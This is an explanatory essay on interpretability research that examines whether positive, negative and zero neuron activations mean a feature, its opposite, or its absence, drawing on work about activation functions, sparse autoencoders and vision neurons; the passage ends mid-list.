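# What the sign of a neuron's activation means

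## What the assumption says and how a neuron gets its value

An artificial neural network is a calculation made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number. To explain what a trained network does, researchers often start by studying one neuron at a time. They collect the images or texts that give the neuron its largest values and look for what these have in common. If nearly all of them are images of dog snouts, the researchers call the neuron a dog-snout detector.

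That procedure leaves part of the neuron's range unexplained, because the number can also be zero and, in many networks, negative. A natural way to fill the gap is to treat the number as a reading on a scale with zero in the middle. This sign assumption bundles three claims:

- A positive value means that a certain feature is present in the input.
- A negative value means that an opposing feature is present.
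- Zero means that neither is present.

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the direction of an edge or the topic of a sentence. An opposing feature is the other end of the same scale. If the feature is enthusiasm, a scathing review has the opposing feature, while a train timetable merely lacks enthusiasm. Each claim needs its own evidence, since the claim about positive values can easily be true of a neuron when the other two are false.

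In vision, for example, a neuron might take two neighbouring pixels and subtract the brightness of the right one from that of the left one. A patch with brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right gives 2, the reversed patch gives −2, and an even patch gives 0. A positive value means an edge from light to dark, a negative value means an edge from dark to light, and zero means no edge, so all three claims hold. Trained networks do contain such reversed edges, though not always inside one neuron. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, compared each first-layer filter of the image classifier AlexNet with the filter most unlike it (a filter is the set of weights that a neuron applies to a patch of the image). The two looked almost exactly opposite. They attribute this to AlexNet discarding negative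 values, which means the network has to learn a second filter for the reversed edge, and that edge then appears as a positive value of a different neuron.

A language model, for example, represents words as lists of numbers called embeddings. Subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" gives a direction that tracks gender. A neuron whose weights lay along this direction would have a positive value for "uncle", a negative value for "aunt" and a value near zero for "gravel".

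Both examples suit the assumption unusually well, because light versus dark and male versus female are scales with two ends. Many features aren't like this. Cookery, for example, has no obvious opposite, so a negative activation has no obvious meaning for a cookery neuron.

### From inputs to activation

A neuron computes its value in two steps. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

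z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This weighted sum z is called the pre-activation. The neuron applies a fixed function f, the activation function, to z and passes on the result a = f(z), the activation. Training sets the weights and the bias, while the network's designer chooses f, usually the same one for a whole layer.

The network multiplies a neuron's activation by a set of numbers called the neuron's output weights. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the products are added to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer takes its input from and adds its results to. A neuron with activation a and output weights u adds the vector a·u to the stream. Doubling the activation doubles the added vector, and a negative activation makes it point opposite to u.

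Output weights can be negative, so a positive activation may count against an answer. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines a small network that classifies inputs as true or false. One of its neurons has a positive activation but a negative output weight, so it offsets the positive contributions of two other neurons. The paper calls such neurons "negative witnesses", since their positive activations are evidence for the answer "false". The sign of a neuron's activation therefore doesn't determine the sign of its effect, and the sign assumption concerns only the activation.

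### Four activation functions

Most of what follows turns on four choices of f.

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU by imagining that z is multiplied at random by one or zero, with probability Φ(z) of one. The average result, z · Φ(z), is the formula for GELU. For z = 2, the probability is about 98 percent and the average is about 1.95; for z = −2, the probability is about 2 percent and the average is about −0.05. SiLU replaces Φ with the logistic function σ. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) points out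 that ReLU, GELU and SiLU all multiply z by a gate that runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as z rises. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while the other two rise smoothly.

Tanh belongs to an older family. *Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, describes it as a scaled and shifted logistic function that is centred on zero and maps every input to a value between −1 and 1.

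| Pre-activation | −2 | 0 | 2 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GELU | about −0.05 | 0 | about 1.95 | about −0.17 |
| SiLU | about −0.24 | 0 | about 1.76 | about −0.28 |
| tanh | about −0.96 | 0 | about 0.96 | −1 (never reached) |

Tanh gives outputs of equal size and opposite sign for −2 and 2. GELU's output for 2 is about forty times larger in magnitude than its output for −2, and SiLU's is about seven times larger. Neither function has an upper limit, but both have a minimum. GELU's is about −0.17, near z = −0.75, according to *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023). SiLU's is about −0.28, near z = −1.28, according to Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. As z falls below those points, both outputs rise back towards zero. A GELU or SiLU neuron that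 represented a scale with two ends would therefore have almost no room for the negative end.

### Why "the neuron was negative" is ambiguous

A sentence like "the neuron was negative for this image" can refer to the pre-activation or the activation, and the difference matters for three of the four functions.

With ReLU the activation is never negative, so the claim about negative values does not apply. The pre-activation may be −2 for one image and −0.1 for another, and that difference may reveal something about which patterns the weights respond to, but the next layer receives 0 in both cases. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to methods that study ReLU networks after the activation function, because a concept that lowers a neuron's pre-activation and a concept that has no effect on it both show up as zero. They therefore search for the inputs that give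 a neuron its lowest pre-activations.

GELU and SiLU do not preserve order below zero. A GELU neuron outputs about −0.05 for a pre-activation of −0.1 and also for one of −2, so the next layer receives nearly the same value whether the weighted sum was just below zero or far below it. Ranking texts by a GELU neuron's activation would therefore put those with pre-activations near −0.75 at the bottom and the strongly negative ones close to texts with an activation of zero. Ranking by pre-activation would put the strongly negative ones at the bottom. Tanh, by contrast, preserves both the sign and the order of pre-activations.

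When every input to a neuron is zero, its pre-activation equals its bias, which training can make positive or negative. A pre-activation of zero is therefore not a natural baseline either.

Inconsistent notation also causes confusion. Elfwing and colleagues write *a* for the activation, while *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses *a* for the pre-activation and also calls the weighted sum the neuron's output. A claim about negative *a* in one paper therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

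### Features do not line up neatly with neurons

The assumption also depends on each neuron corresponding to one feature or one pair of opposites, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

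A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the layer holds x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that one active feature makes several others appear weakly active. When most features are absent from most inputs, the interference seldom does much harm. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*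 (2022) stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are distinct, though superposition may cause some of the polysemanticity.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. They lean towards defining it as any property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably use a neuron to represent, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They are firmer about the word "neuron", which they typically reserve for directions singled out by something in the architecture, such as an activation function. The residual stream has no such directions. Rotating all of its coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give an identical model, so the sign of a single entry in the stream has no special meaning.

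### What a negative value could mean

Under the sign assumption, a neuron's negative value on an input can be read as the presence of an opposing feature. The two-pixel neuron is a clear example. For a trained neuron, this reading requires that what the low-activation inputs have in common lies on the same scale as what the high-activation inputs have in common. Inputs from the middle of that scale should produce activations in between.

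The value may instead come from a concept that suppresses the neuron. Under Hesse and colleagues' definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. In their example, an image classifier's evidence for "Irish setter" grows when the snouts of other breeds are missing. A spaniel's snout is good evidence against a setter, though it is not the opposite of one. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the snout and positive input from somewhere else. The definition does not require the activation to fall below zero, so a concept that lowers it from 3 to 1 still suppresses the neuron.

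A neuron's negative values could also represent a second, unrelated feature. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features occurred densely, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored the four most important as antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair at opposite ends of one line. The features had no meaning that could have made them opposites, and pairing them saved space. A similar line in a language model could have chess at one end and knitting at the other, and someone who held the sign assumption would look for a sense in which knitting opposes chess. The evidence is indirect, though, because the paired features shared a direction in a layer that had no activation function of its own, which is quite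 different from a GELU neuron in a large model.

Finally, the network may not use the negative value at all. ReLU guarantees this by setting every negative pre-activation to zero. GELU and SiLU let a small negative number through, and no collection of inputs can show whether later layers depend on it. Testing this requires an ablation, in which researchers replace the neuron's value and measure how much worse the network performs. Clamping is the appropriate ablation here because it sets only the negative values to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

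More than one of these readings can apply to the same neuron. The pre-activation is a sum over many inputs, so a neuron may go negative because of a suppressing concept in one text and an unrelated feature in the next.

### Why researchers looked only at large positive values

Reading a neuron by its largest values made sense for the rectifier networks in which the habit took hold. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported that these networks performed as well as tanh networks or better. They argued partly from biology, where an estimated 1 to 4 percent of brain neurons are active at any one time. Rectifiers likewise output true zeros, for about half of the hidden units straight after a uniform random initialisation. Glorot and colleagues called the rectifier one-sided because it responds to the reverse of an exciting pattern with zero, whereas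 tanh responds with a strongly negative value. They also noted that a rectifier network needs twice as many hidden units to represent opposites efficiently. Since only a rectifier's positive values differ from one another, an interpreter who ignores everything else misses nothing that the neuron passes on.

Researchers built tools around that fact. Standard feature visualisation searches for the input that maximises a neuron's activation. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scores a neuron's interpretability by the average similarity of the images that produce its highest activations, so the images that produce its lowest activations don't affect the score.

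Some researchers also studied the images that leave a neuron inactive, and came closer to the full assumption. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) studied units restricted to the values zero and one. Some of these units were on for every image in certain classes and off for every image in certain others. The paper calls these "positive classes" and "negative classes" and gives them weights of 1 and −1 in a simple classifier, with 0 for the ambiguous classes. This is nearly the sign assumption, applied to classes instead of features. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) averages all the images for which a neuron stays inactive and calls the result a "complementary suppression feature". This average mixes images that suppress the neuron with images that have no effect on it, so it isn't enough to show that the neuron has an opposing feature.

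Smooth functions changed what an inactive neuron passes on, but they were introduced to improve performance. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued for GELU because it was more accurate, with a median error of 7.89 percent on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, against 8.16 percent for ReLU. Elfwing and colleagues tried SiLU on a hard variant of Tetris, where shallow networks averaged a score of 214 with it and 191 with ReLU. They also valued its dip below zero as a "soft floor" that discourages very large weights. Developers of language models then widely adopted both functions. Kong and colleagues describe the focus on high positive values as an assumption inherited from rectified networks, and they found that clamping about 1 percent of the neurons in each layer damaged a model's grammar. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply the SiLU output by a second weighted sum that has no activation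 function. That sum can be negative and of any size, so SiLU's minimum of −0.28 no longer limits the neuron's value.

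## Units that pass positive and negative values alike

The sign assumption is most likely to hold for units whose activation function is odd, meaning that f(−z) = −f(z) for every z. Tanh is odd, and so is the identity function f(z) = z, which the two-pixel edge neuron uses to pass on its weighted sum unchanged. An odd unit's negative outputs cover the same range of magnitudes as its positive outputs, which leaves as much room for an opposing feature as for the feature itself. The unit outputs 0 when its pre-activation is 0, because f(0) must equal −f(0) and only 0 equals its own negative.

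Tanh units are now mostly of historical interest in language models, but some tools that researchers use to analyse newer models have the same symmetry.

### Reversing the signs changes nothing

Take an odd unit with input weights w, bias b and output weights u. For an input x, it contributes f(w·x + b)·u to the next layer. Now reverse the sign of all the weights and of the bias. The pre-activation becomes −(w·x + b), and the contribution becomes

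f(−(w·x + b)) · (−u) = −f(w·x + b) · (−u) = f(w·x + b) · u

Suppose a neuron subtracts the brightness of the right pixel from that of the left, applies tanh and has an output weight of 5. A patch with brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right gives a pre-activation of 2, an activation of about 0.96 and a contribution of about 4.8. Reversing the signs of both input weights and the output weight changes the pre-activation to −2 and the activation to about −0.96, but the output weight is now −5, so the contribution is still about 4.8.

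The two networks produce the same output for every input, yet one represents an edge from light to dark with a positive value and the other with a negative value. Each unit can be reversed independently, so a layer of n odd units has 2ⁿ versions that behave identically. Calling one end of a unit positive is therefore a convention, even when the two ends are true opposites.

Training doesn't favour a network over its sign-reversed copy. If the starting weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, the two are equally likely starting points, and the usual training methods keep them sign-reversed copies of each other at every step. A unit that separates praise from criticism is therefore as likely to be negative for praise as positive.

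The argument counts against the claim that a positive value marks the presence of a feature, but it doesn't settle whether the two ends are opposites. If an odd unit has a recognisable feature at only one end, that end will be negative about half the time, and someone who collects only the highest-activating inputs will then miss the feature. ReLU units don't have this symmetry, because a reversed ReLU unit outputs 0 where the original outputs 2. Gated neurons have a partial version of it, in which only the linear input branch and the output weights change sign.

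### Cells that track quotes and line lengths

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent, meaning that they read a text one step at a time and carried a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. In one popular design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, each unit has a memory cell that it updates at every step:

new memory = keep × old memory + write × candidate

output = read × tanh(new memory)

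The keep, write and read gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The candidate comes from a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Sign reversal works here too. Reversing the weights and bias that produce a cell's candidate reverses the candidate, and with it the memory and the output, at every step from a starting memory of zero. Reversing all the weights that multiply this output, including those that feed the gates at the next step, cancels the change. (The weight that links a cell's output to its own next candidate belongs to both groups, so it reverses twice and ends up where it started.)

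Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They drew all the starting parameters uniformly from −0.08 to 0.08, a range that favoured neither sign. They coloured the text by the tanh of individual cells, from red at −1 to blue at +1, and found several cells with behaviour they could describe. One cell started each line at a high value and slowly decayed until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or within the parentheses after an "if" statement. Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. One quote cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training carried error signals back only 100.

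None of these cells tracks a feature with a true opposite, as positive sentiment has in negative sentiment. The opposite end of a quote cell's range corresponds to text outside quotation marks, which just lacks the feature. The line-length cell tracks a quantity, so the two ends of its range correspond to the start and end of a line. If its value crosses zero in between, it does so at an arbitrary column.

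A network can represent "absent" by −1 as well as by 0. Suppose a later unit multiplies the cell's value by v and adds a bias b. The result is b + v when the cell is at +1 and b − v when it is at −1. A cell that used 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent" would give the same two results with a weight of 2v and a bias of b − v. So even a large negative value in a symmetric unit may simply mean that a feature is absent. Zero, which means "neither" under the sign assumption, may rarely occur.

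### The sentiment unit

The best-known unit that does fit the assumption comes from a model of product reviews. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. The model had one layer of 4,096 units. It was trained only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character in English text, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

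Afterwards Radford and colleagues used the model's memory cells, passed through tanh, as inputs to simple classifiers. The classifiers did well with very few labelled examples when a penalty pushed most of their weights to zero, which suggested that only a few of the 4,096 units mattered. The researchers checked how much each unit contributed and found a single one that tracked sentiment.

They ran the model on IMDB film reviews and plotted this unit's final value for each one. The values formed two humps that clearly separated positive from negative reviews. A cut-off on this value alone classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together and 91.87 percent for a strong earlier method that learned from labelled reviews. The unit's value also changed within a review, following the tone of the passage the model had just read.

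The researchers then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At +1 the model wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken or ill-fitting products. The negative setting was less reliable. Every review sampled at −1 contained some negative sentences, but a few also contained praise, including one that began "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

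This is good evidence for two of the three claims. Praise and criticism are opposite ends of one scale, the unit's values separate them, and pushing the unit's value in either direction shifts the sentiment of the generated text in the same direction. The evidence for the claim about zero is much weaker. Radford and colleagues fitted the cut-off to labelled reviews, so it need not lie at zero, and they reported no text generated with the unit held at zero. The IMDB task also has only two labels, so it has no category for lukewarm reviews. On a benchmark with finer grades of sentiment, the model scored 52.9 percent, just below the previous best of 53.6, although it had beaten the previous best when the only labels were positive and negative. That test used all the units, so it doesn't show what values the sentiment unit takes on neutral text.

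One unit out of 4,096 also cannot show that such units are common. Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represented sentiment so cleanly. They suggest that sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the next words of a review, and that the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, may make a concept more likely to get its own unit.

### How sparse autoencoders split an axis in two

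Because neurons are often polysemantic, many researchers now study language models through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained on the activity of one layer. It describes each activity vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given a vector x, it first computes a score for each dictionary entry, s = W(x − b), and then sets most of the scores to zero. The numbers that remain are the values of its latents, a₁, a₂ and so on. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector as

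x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

where each d is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Latents are units of the autoencoder rather than of the language model, so evidence about their signs bears on neurons only indirectly. They are still a good place to look for two-ended features, because they tend to be easier to interpret than neurons and because their designers can choose whether to allow negative values.

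Most sparse autoencoder designs don't allow units to pass negative values. A ReLU autoencoder sets every negative score to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest scores, with k fixed in advance, and also passes no negative values. Both can therefore add a latent's direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that each latent in a ReLU autoencoder responds on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Moving far enough along an axis in one direction switches the latent on, and moving the other way leaves it off.

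Suppose a language model stores sentiment along a direction v, with praise at +v and criticism at −v. A one-sided latent with direction v can represent only the praise, so the autoencoder needs a second latent, with a direction close to −v, to represent criticism. The autoencoder then uses two numbers for what the Amazon model held in one, and a researcher who looked only at its dictionary would conclude that praise and criticism were separate features.

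Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2026), in *AbsTopK*, trace the split to an explicit constraint. They show that common autoencoders each perform one step of a standard method for finding sparse descriptions. For the ReLU version, that step chooses the latent value a that minimises

½(a − s)² + λa, subject to a ≥ 0

where λ sets the price of using the latent. The solution is max(s − λ, 0), a ReLU with a shifted threshold. The TopK version has a cap on the number of active latents in place of the price, but the condition a ≥ 0 is still there. That condition comes from the autoencoder's designers. One-sided latents are therefore no evidence that the underlying features are one-sided.

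### Keeping the largest scores with their signs

AbsTopK drops the condition. It ranks the scores by magnitude, keeps the k largest together with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With six latents and k = 3, the two rules might give the following results:

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | −3.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| TopK keeps | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
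| AbsTopK keeps | 2.1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |

TopK discards the score of latent 2, the strongest, because it is negative, and keeps the weak score of latent 3 instead. AbsTopK keeps the score of latent 2 and so subtracts 3.4 times that latent's direction. A TopK dictionary would need another latent pointing the opposite way to do the same. AbsTopK is an odd function, so the sign reversal argument applies to its latents too, and which end of a latent comes out positive is again arbitrary.

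Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two middle layers of each of the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold and otherwise outputs zero. They limited the number of active latents to about a tenth of the layer's dimensions. AbsTopK reconstructed the layer's activity more accurately than the other two at most of the sparsity levels they tried.

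They also ran six standard tests of how useful the latents are at each of the eight layers, for 48 comparisons in total. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 and tied in one. It won at all eight layers on two tests that involve removing latents. In one of these, a classifier has learned to confuse gender with profession, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The test measures how much of the confusion disappears when researchers set a few latents to zero. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, AbsTopK scored 0.35, TopK 0.26 and JumpReLU 0.28. The results were closer on a test of how well a handful of latents predict a text's topic, language or sentiment, where AbsTopK came first at six of the eight layers.

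The researchers steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B by altering their activity to make them safer, and measured the result with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Qwen3-4B scored 17.0 without steering. Steering at layer 18 raised its score to 81.3 with an AbsTopK latent, 78.2 with a TopK latent, and 80.6 with a difference-in-means direction, which is found by subtracting the average activity on one set of labelled texts from the average on another. The AbsTopK latent also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the least, from 77.3 to 75.9. At the other three layers tested, the difference-in-means direction scored slightly higher on HarmBench.

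These results measure usefulness and are little evidence of what the negative values mean. Steering towards refusal pushes the model in one direction, so a latent can do it well even if its other end has no meaning. The advantage in removing gender information fits the idea of a two-ended latent, since setting one signed latent to zero would remove both "male" and "female", whereas a one-sided dictionary would require finding and removing two latents. The paper also reports that *AbsTopK* lets single latents represent contrasting concepts, and its standing example is male against female. That supports the view that some latents have opposing ends, though the paper doesn't count how many do.

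### Worse reconstruction on real activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also tested AbsTopK, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, but got a different result. They wanted autoencoders that learn the same dictionary on every training run. They count two dictionaries as the same if only the order and signs of their entries differ, which assumes that the sign reversal argument is correct. They compared TopK with AbsTopK on two kinds of artificial data, on the small language model Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. Every autoencoder had 4,096 latents, with up to 40 active at once.

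The table gives TopK's result first and AbsTopK's second. Lower reconstruction error is better. Dictionary similarity compares separate training runs and is 1 if they found the same directions. Overlap is the proportion of active latents that two runs share on the same input.

| Data | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.447 → 0.318 | 0.606 → 0.935 | 0.113 → 0.487 |
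| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 → 0.303 | 0.633 → 0.804 | 0.149 → 0.393 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 → 0.177 | 0.813 → 0.873 | 0.398 → 0.631 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 → 0.235 | 0.836 → 0.862 | 0.519 → 0.524 |

AbsTopK gave more consistent dictionaries than TopK throughout. Its reconstruction error was 29 and 15 percent lower than TopK's on the artificial data, but about 7 percent higher on Pythia-160M and 8 percent higher on DINOv2. The artificial data favoured AbsTopK by design, because Nelson and colleagues built each vector from concepts with strengths drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, which made every concept negative as often as positive. If most features in real networks were also two-sided, AbsTopK should have kept some of its lead in reconstruction there. The loss of that lead hints that most are not, although real activations differ from the artificial ones in many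 other respects.

The two groups also disagree about usefulness. In the earlier work, AbsTopK won two removal tests at every layer. On Pythia-160M, it did worse than TopK on both, scoring 0.330 against 0.381 for removing a misleading association and 0.031 against 0.043 for affecting only the intended concept. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the first test favours TopK because it sets latents to zero, which in a TopK dictionary clearly means that a concept is absent. In a signed dictionary, zero lies between negative and positive values, so setting a latent to zero from −3 raises its value.

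Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict over reconstruction, but they did not test which one matters. Several differences could be responsible. They scaled all inputs and dictionary directions to length one, started the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and added a penalty to keep latents from falling out of use. They trained the Pythia autoencoders on 512 million tokens in batches of 2,048, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with batches of 4,096. Zhu and colleagues also used 16 latents for every dimension of the layer, while Nelson and colleagues used about five. Merging two one-sided latents into one should save the most in a small dictionary, so this difference makes AbsTopK's loss more surprising.

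The loss may also have more to do with how the autoencoder computes its scores than with signed latents. Nelson and colleagues built another version that kept the signs but refined its choice of latents over five steps, and added a penalty on latents that are active together and point in similar directions. It had the lowest error of the versions they tried, at 0.148 on Pythia-160M and 0.191 on DINOv2. They didn't give a TopK autoencoder the same refinements, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of signs from that of a better encoder.

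### How often the two sides are opposites

Neither paper shows that the positive and negative values of most latents represent opposite concepts. Low reconstruction error would be weak evidence for this, because a signed latent can also save space by using positive values for one feature and negative values for an unrelated one that seldom occurs with it, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) studied what the two signs mean directly in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoder outputs zero when a score is close to zero, within a set band, and a signed value otherwise. They trained it on three sites halfway through each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared it with a one-sided design called the gated sparse autoencoder, which is unrelated to gated neurons.

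They first calculated how common opposite features must be for signed latents to save storage. If a fraction p of all features come in exactly opposite pairs, H(1 − p/2) signed latents can replace H one-sided ones. Their design stores three extra numbers per latent, so for layers with 2,048 dimensions, a signed dictionary takes less storage once p exceeds about 0.29 percent. It can therefore be smaller even if more than 99 percent of features have no opposite.

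The signed autoencoder performed well by the usual measures. With 16,384 latents, about 64 of them active at a time, it explained nearly as much of the variation in the activity as a one-sided autoencoder with 32,768 latents, or slightly more, at all six sites. This is weak evidence that each signed latent can replace two one-sided latents, because the one-sided autoencoder also lost almost nothing when the researchers halved its number of latents, many of which were never active. At five of the six sites, its two sizes differed by about 0.1 percentage points of variation explained or less, and at the sixth the smaller one did better.

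Wieciech and colleagues then counted the latents that used both signs, requiring at least 32 tokens for each sign. The proportion ranged from 3.9 percent at one site in SmolLM3-3B to 76.7 percent at another site in the same model, where the dictionary was half as wide. Whether a latent uses both signs therefore depends heavily on the layer and the size of the dictionary. The researchers warn that these figures don't estimate how many features have opposites, because a latent also counts if its two signs respond to unrelated topics.

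Finally, they ran a blinded audit in which judges tried to name an opposition between a latent's two sides. The judges rarely could, for this autoencoder or any other in the comparison, including when the two sides were a pair of one-sided latents with almost exactly opposite directions. One of the signed latents that Wieciech and colleagues had picked out as two-sided responded to "Parent Revolution" on one side and to media outlets owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other, and someone determined to find an opposition between them could probably invent one.

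Raising and lowering a single signed latent did have opposite effects on the language model's output, whereas using a pair of supposedly opposite one-sided latents did not give the same control. This is useful for steering, but it doesn't require the latent's positive and negative values to have opposite meanings. If adding a small amount of some direction makes a word more likely, subtracting the same amount will usually make it less likely by about as much, whatever the direction represents. The sentiment unit passed a harder test, because the text generated with the unit set to −1 was recognisably the opposite of the text generated at +1.

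The audit covered only the middle layers of two models, each with at most about three billion parameters, and there might still be opposites that judges can't name. It is still the most direct evidence available on units that can take either sign, and it found no recognisable pair of opposites in most of them.

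## What the lowest-activating images of vision neurons show

Few sparse autoencoder latents have recognisable opposites, but a network's own neurons may behave differently. Image classifiers allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare a neuron's highest-activating and lowest-activating images. If a negative value means that an opposing feature is present, the lowest-activating images should show the opposite of the highest-activating ones.

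### How researchers find these images

The simplest way to find a neuron's lowest-activating images is to run a large collection of images through the network, record the neuron's pre-activation for each one, and sort the images by it. Sorting by a ReLU neuron's activation would often leave most of the images tied at 0.

The alternative is to construct an image. Optimisation starts from random noise x, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the pre-activation z, and repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers it:

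new x = x − η ∇z(x)

Here ∇z(x) lists the effect of each pixel on z(x), and η is a small step size. The same procedure finds a highest-activating image if the minus sign is changed to a plus.

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes weaknesses in both methods. A collection of photographs may not contain the most informative images. Researchers often inspect the nine highest-activating photographs, but these may reflect only one of several features that excite the neuron. Optimisation can produce images that no collection contains, but without constraints the results are often uninterpretable.

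Contrast can also distort the ranking, since a vivid image usually moves a pre-activation further in either direction than a faint copy. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke et al., 2026) applied both methods to neurons in animal brains, with all images first rescaled to the same overall contrast.

### Reversed colours in the first layer

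*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compared the lowest- and highest-activating images for neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier with ReLU neurons. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first layer, Conv2d0, a neuron's lowest-activating images looked roughly like its highest-activating ones with the colours reversed. For example, if the highest-activating images had orange above black, the lowest-activating ones had black above orange. In a late layer, mixed5a, the two sets of images had no apparent relation.

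The reversal in the first layer follows from the formula for a first-layer neuron's pre-activation, z = w·x + b, where x is the pixel values. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey, reversing an image's colours turns x into −x, and the pre-activation becomes −w·x + b. Among all possible images of equal contrast, the one with the lowest pre-activation is therefore the reverse of the one with the highest, as with the two-pixel edge neuron. The finding is evidence that first-layer neurons have opposite ends, but not that training was needed to produce them, because the same reversal occurs whatever the weights are.

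This argument fails in later layers, because their inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons and can't be negative. A later neuron reaches its highest values when the inputs with positive weights are active, and its lowest when the inputs with negative weights are active. The two groups of inputs may detect unrelated things.

Karantzas and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they simulated two standard types of brain cell. Their simple cell was a weighted sum of pixels, and its lowest-activating images had stripes at the preferred orientation with the light and dark bands shifted. Their complex cell squared several such sums and pooled them, and its lowest-activating images had nothing in common.

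Because ReLU discards negative values, Hamblin and colleagues conclude that networks don't learn negative weights in order to produce large negative values. The lowest-activating images show which patterns lower the neuron's value before ReLU, but the neuron outputs zero however far below zero that value falls.

### Can people predict the lowest-activating image?

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether 48 online participants could predict the low end of a feature from its high end. They used 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1: Conv2d0, Mixed4a in the middle and Mixed5a near the end.

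Each feature was a direction in a layer's activation space rather than a single neuron. To find these directions, the researchers recorded each layer's activity on ImageNet images, grouped similar activity patterns into 1,000 clusters, and took the centres of 15 randomly chosen clusters. They chose this method because people had found such directions particularly easy to interpret in earlier work. They then scored images by how strongly the layer's pre-activations pointed along each direction.

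In each trial, a participant saw six example images, which were the second to seventh highest-activating images for the feature. Beside them were nine other images:

- the highest-activating image
- the lowest-activating image
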